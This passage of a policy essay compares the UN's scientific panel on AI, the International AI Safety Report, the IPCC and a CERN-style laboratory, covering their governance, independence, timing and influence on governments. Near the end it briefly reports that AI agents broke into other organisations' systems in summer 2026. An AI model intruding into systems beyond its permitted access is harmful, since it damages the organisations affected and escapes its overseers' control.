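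That delay matters because open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones. If the four-month gap that Epoch AI estimated in 2026 also applied to this ability in 2025, anyone could have downloaded an equally capable model before even the key update appeared. A health ministry would have got an earlier warning from Anthropic's announcement, but it would have had to rely on the company's own tests.

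The chair's independence has also made it easy for governments to stay away. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that the United States had declined to back the second edition after supporting the first. The report kept all its findings, but American officials did not have to explain which ones they rejected, as they might have had to in an approval session.

### How governments set up the UN Panel

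World leaders agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI, as part of a UN pact on digital technology. They took almost a year to settle the panel's terms. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Panel's main task is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. It produces one summary report a year, and the UN General Assembly lets it add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines. A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025),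 limited the Panel to non-military AI.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, announced his list for the 40 seats on 4 February 2026. There were more than 2,600 candidates. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that two UN agencies and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them. The list included two Americans, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so the two Americans do not represent the US government.

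This was fortunate for them, because the United States opposed the whole list. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations record, Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members recorded no vote. Newsday notes that American allies supported the Panel.

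The American representative complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, she said, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper. The Panel only writes reports and has no authority over AI, but its critics may fear that stronger institutions will follow. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all.

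Almost 17 months passed between the leaders' agreement and the appointment of the experts, who then published a preliminary report in less than five months. They held their first in-person meeting in Madrid in April, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments did not have line-by-line control of the text, but their negotiations took up most of the time before the report was published.

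### The preliminary report and its reception

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, chiefly warned that safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities. A panel with an approval session might have struggled to get every government with a large AI industry to accept that warning.

The scientists mostly left policy advice to others. At the launch, Guterres told governments "Do not wait", in remarks published by the United Nations (2026). Ressa said that humanity would fail to gain what AI promised if the world stayed on its present course, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This division of labour formally protects the report's neutrality, but a sceptical government may not distinguish the panel's views from those of Ressa, its co-chair.

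The Panel presented its evidence five days later at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. About 170 countries took part, and Guterres later said that 111 of them had never joined any discussion on AI before. A free, readable summary may be more useful to officials from those countries than to officials from Britain or China, which have their own experts.

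The report had no obvious next step in Geneva. Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the discussions on safe AI there. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats are working separately. They want a formal channel to carry the Panel's evidence into the negotiations before the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Panel is due to produce its first full annual report for that dialogue. The IPCC has had such a channel for decades, because the officials who approve its summaries often also belong to their governments' climate delegations.

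### Independent of whom?

Tony Oweke used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, June 2026), he describes scientific assessment as a balance between legitimacy and credibility. Governments regard a body as legitimate if it responds to their priorities and represents different kinds of country. Scientists find it credible if its methods are sound and it can publish uncomfortable evidence. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but scientists who have no contact with governments may produce reports that policymakers cannot use.

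The IPCC tries to keep this balance by giving governments and scientists separate jobs. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on anything so detailed for the UN Panel. Developing countries wanted a light form of government guidance and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries fiercely opposed any channel through which governments might influence the findings. Both positions make sense, because a country with few AI scientists has few other ways to get its concerns onto the agenda, while a country with many can expect its concerns to be well represented anyway.

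The governments settled on a vague resolution that did not specify how the Panel would adopt its rules of procedure. At the IPCC, all member governments meet to decide how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. If the UN Panel's experts write their own rules, they gain independence, but a government that dislikes a finding can blame the rules. The American complaint about the choice of members shows how easily this might happen.

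Governments agreed more easily that technology companies should not influence the Panel. Even so, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, which is why Oweke doubts that the Panel can be fully protected from the industry. The United Nations says that conflict-of-interest rules will protect the Panel's independence. Those rules should at least keep the four members away from any chapter on their employers' products.

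Member states also wanted to keep the UN itself at a distance. UN agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI, so governments limited the organisation to administrative support and wanted other agencies to share that work with its digital technology office. The UN announced that the office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO would all provide staff, but that Amandeep Singh Gill, who is Guterres's technology envoy and heads the digital technology office, would coordinate them.

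There is no sign that Gill has interfered with the findings. But he has been promoting Guterres's plan for managing AI risks, and the Panel's evidence supports the case for it. The Panel might find it awkward to publish a brief concluding that part of the plan would not work.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

Guterres set out that plan at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. He called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage these alone, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai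 Safety Framework* (2026). He also wanted countries to share more about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he describes it as something countries could use to build their own safety arrangements. This makes it easier for governments to accept, but also to neglect.

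The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council that the Panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was describing a source of evidence rather than a tester or overseer. The framework's independent evaluations would require experiments on AI models, but the Panel's mandate covers existing research. Governments would have to widen the mandate or give the work to another body, such as the national institutes. The first danger Guterres listed was AI on the battlefield, which the Panel apparently cannot study.

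The Panel's first full report is due in May 2027, only about six months before Guterres's deadline for the framework. If the report leaves out research from the two months before its publication, the framework will rest on evidence at least eight months old when governments finish it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

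Thematic briefs could fill some of the gap. The day before the summit, the Panel released one on how countries can build their own capacity to use and test AI. Guterres used it in Bridgetown to argue that countries should test models in their own languages, so the evidence reached governments within a day. Oweke points out, though, that briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Few governments would object to better testing in African languages or Caribbean creoles, but a hurried brief on which models could help someone make a pathogen would be much more likely to cause a dispute, and an error in it would do more harm.

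### How the three bodies compare

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Governments agree the outline and approve the summary line by line | The chair has the final say; countries' representatives comment | Experts write the text; governments set the mandate and appoint the members |
| Speed | A full assessment every six or seven years | Roughly annual, with shorter updates | Annual, with thematic briefs |
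| Scope | Climate science, impacts and ways to limit warming | Capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | Mainly the British government | Support from within existing UN resources |
| Uptake | Climate agreements and court rulings use its findings | An indirect link to a Californian law | Speeches and discussions at the UN |

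Each funding arrangement gives somebody influence. Britain alone could end the International AI Safety Report, while the UN Panel depends on agencies whose budgets are under pressure. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest a trust fund like the IPCC's to help poorer governments and researchers take part in the UN's AI discussions. The fund would make those discussions more representative, but would not by itself pay for the Panel's scientific work.

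### Has any government acted on an AI assessment?

Citations alone don't show whether a report influenced a government, because governments often cite reports that changed nothing and can be influenced by reports they never cite. Better evidence that an assessment led to a decision would be officials referring to it and then doing something they had not already planned. It is hard to find a clear case of this in AI.

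California offers the best candidate for a case in which Bengio's report influenced a law. In June 2025 a group of experts convened by the governor published advice on frontier AI, which cited the report's first edition among much other evidence. In September the governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law's introduction refers to the group's recommendations. So a finding in Bengio's report could have reached the legislature through the group's advice in about eight months. But Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, had already tried to regulate frontier models in 2024, before the first full edition of Bengio's report came out.

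The European Union is a less clear case because some people worked on both the report and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code. Where the code resembles his report, the ideas may have come from the report, from Bengio himself or from the research behind both.

The UN Panel's influence is even harder to isolate. In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call from Norway and Finland for control of frontier models. The Panel's July report may have encouraged them. But AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and several heads of AI companies had asked for a slower pace. Either would have been enough to worry national leaders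 without the report.

It would be unfair to expect much more from the UN Panel yet, since it has not published its first full report. Governments adopted the climate convention two years after the IPCC's first report. But AI companies may release several generations of models in two years, so the Panel's members cannot count on having that long to prove useful.

### Would a laboratory escape the problem?

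A laboratory's members would not need to edit its papers. CERN's Council sets the laboratory's budget and broad programme, but physicists don't ask Council delegates to approve their results. The teams looking for the Higgs boson announced its discovery on 4 July 2012, using data they had collected as recently as June. An AI laboratory with similar freedom could publish a test result long before an assessment body finished its next report, unless a company or a security agency held the result back.

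Governments could still prevent an unwelcome finding by refusing to pay for the experiment. In 1996 the US Congress cut $2.6 million from the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the amount the agency had spent on gun-injury research the year before. Congress also barred the agency from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control. The agency largely abandoned the subject, and Congress did not set aside money for it again until the 2020 budget.

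A milder case in AI came in February 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That may have been a sensible use of limited staff, but it also changed what the institute was likely to discover, without anyone altering a report.

Members' control over which trials a laboratory runs is harder to see than the changes governments make in an approval session. When governments removed the figures in Berlin, the authors could point to the chapter where they remained. If a laboratory's members turned down a trial of whether AI helps amateurs make pathogens, a health ministry would have no deleted findings to look for. It might assume that nobody had thought of the trial, or that somebody had run it and found nothing.

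A laboratory could reduce the danger by publishing all its scientists' proposals for major experiments and the members' reasons for refusing any of them. A budget fixed for several years would also help, although the scientists would know that another negotiation was coming. An assessment panel has an advantage here because it doesn't have to ask governments to fund an important experiment before telling them that nobody has done it.
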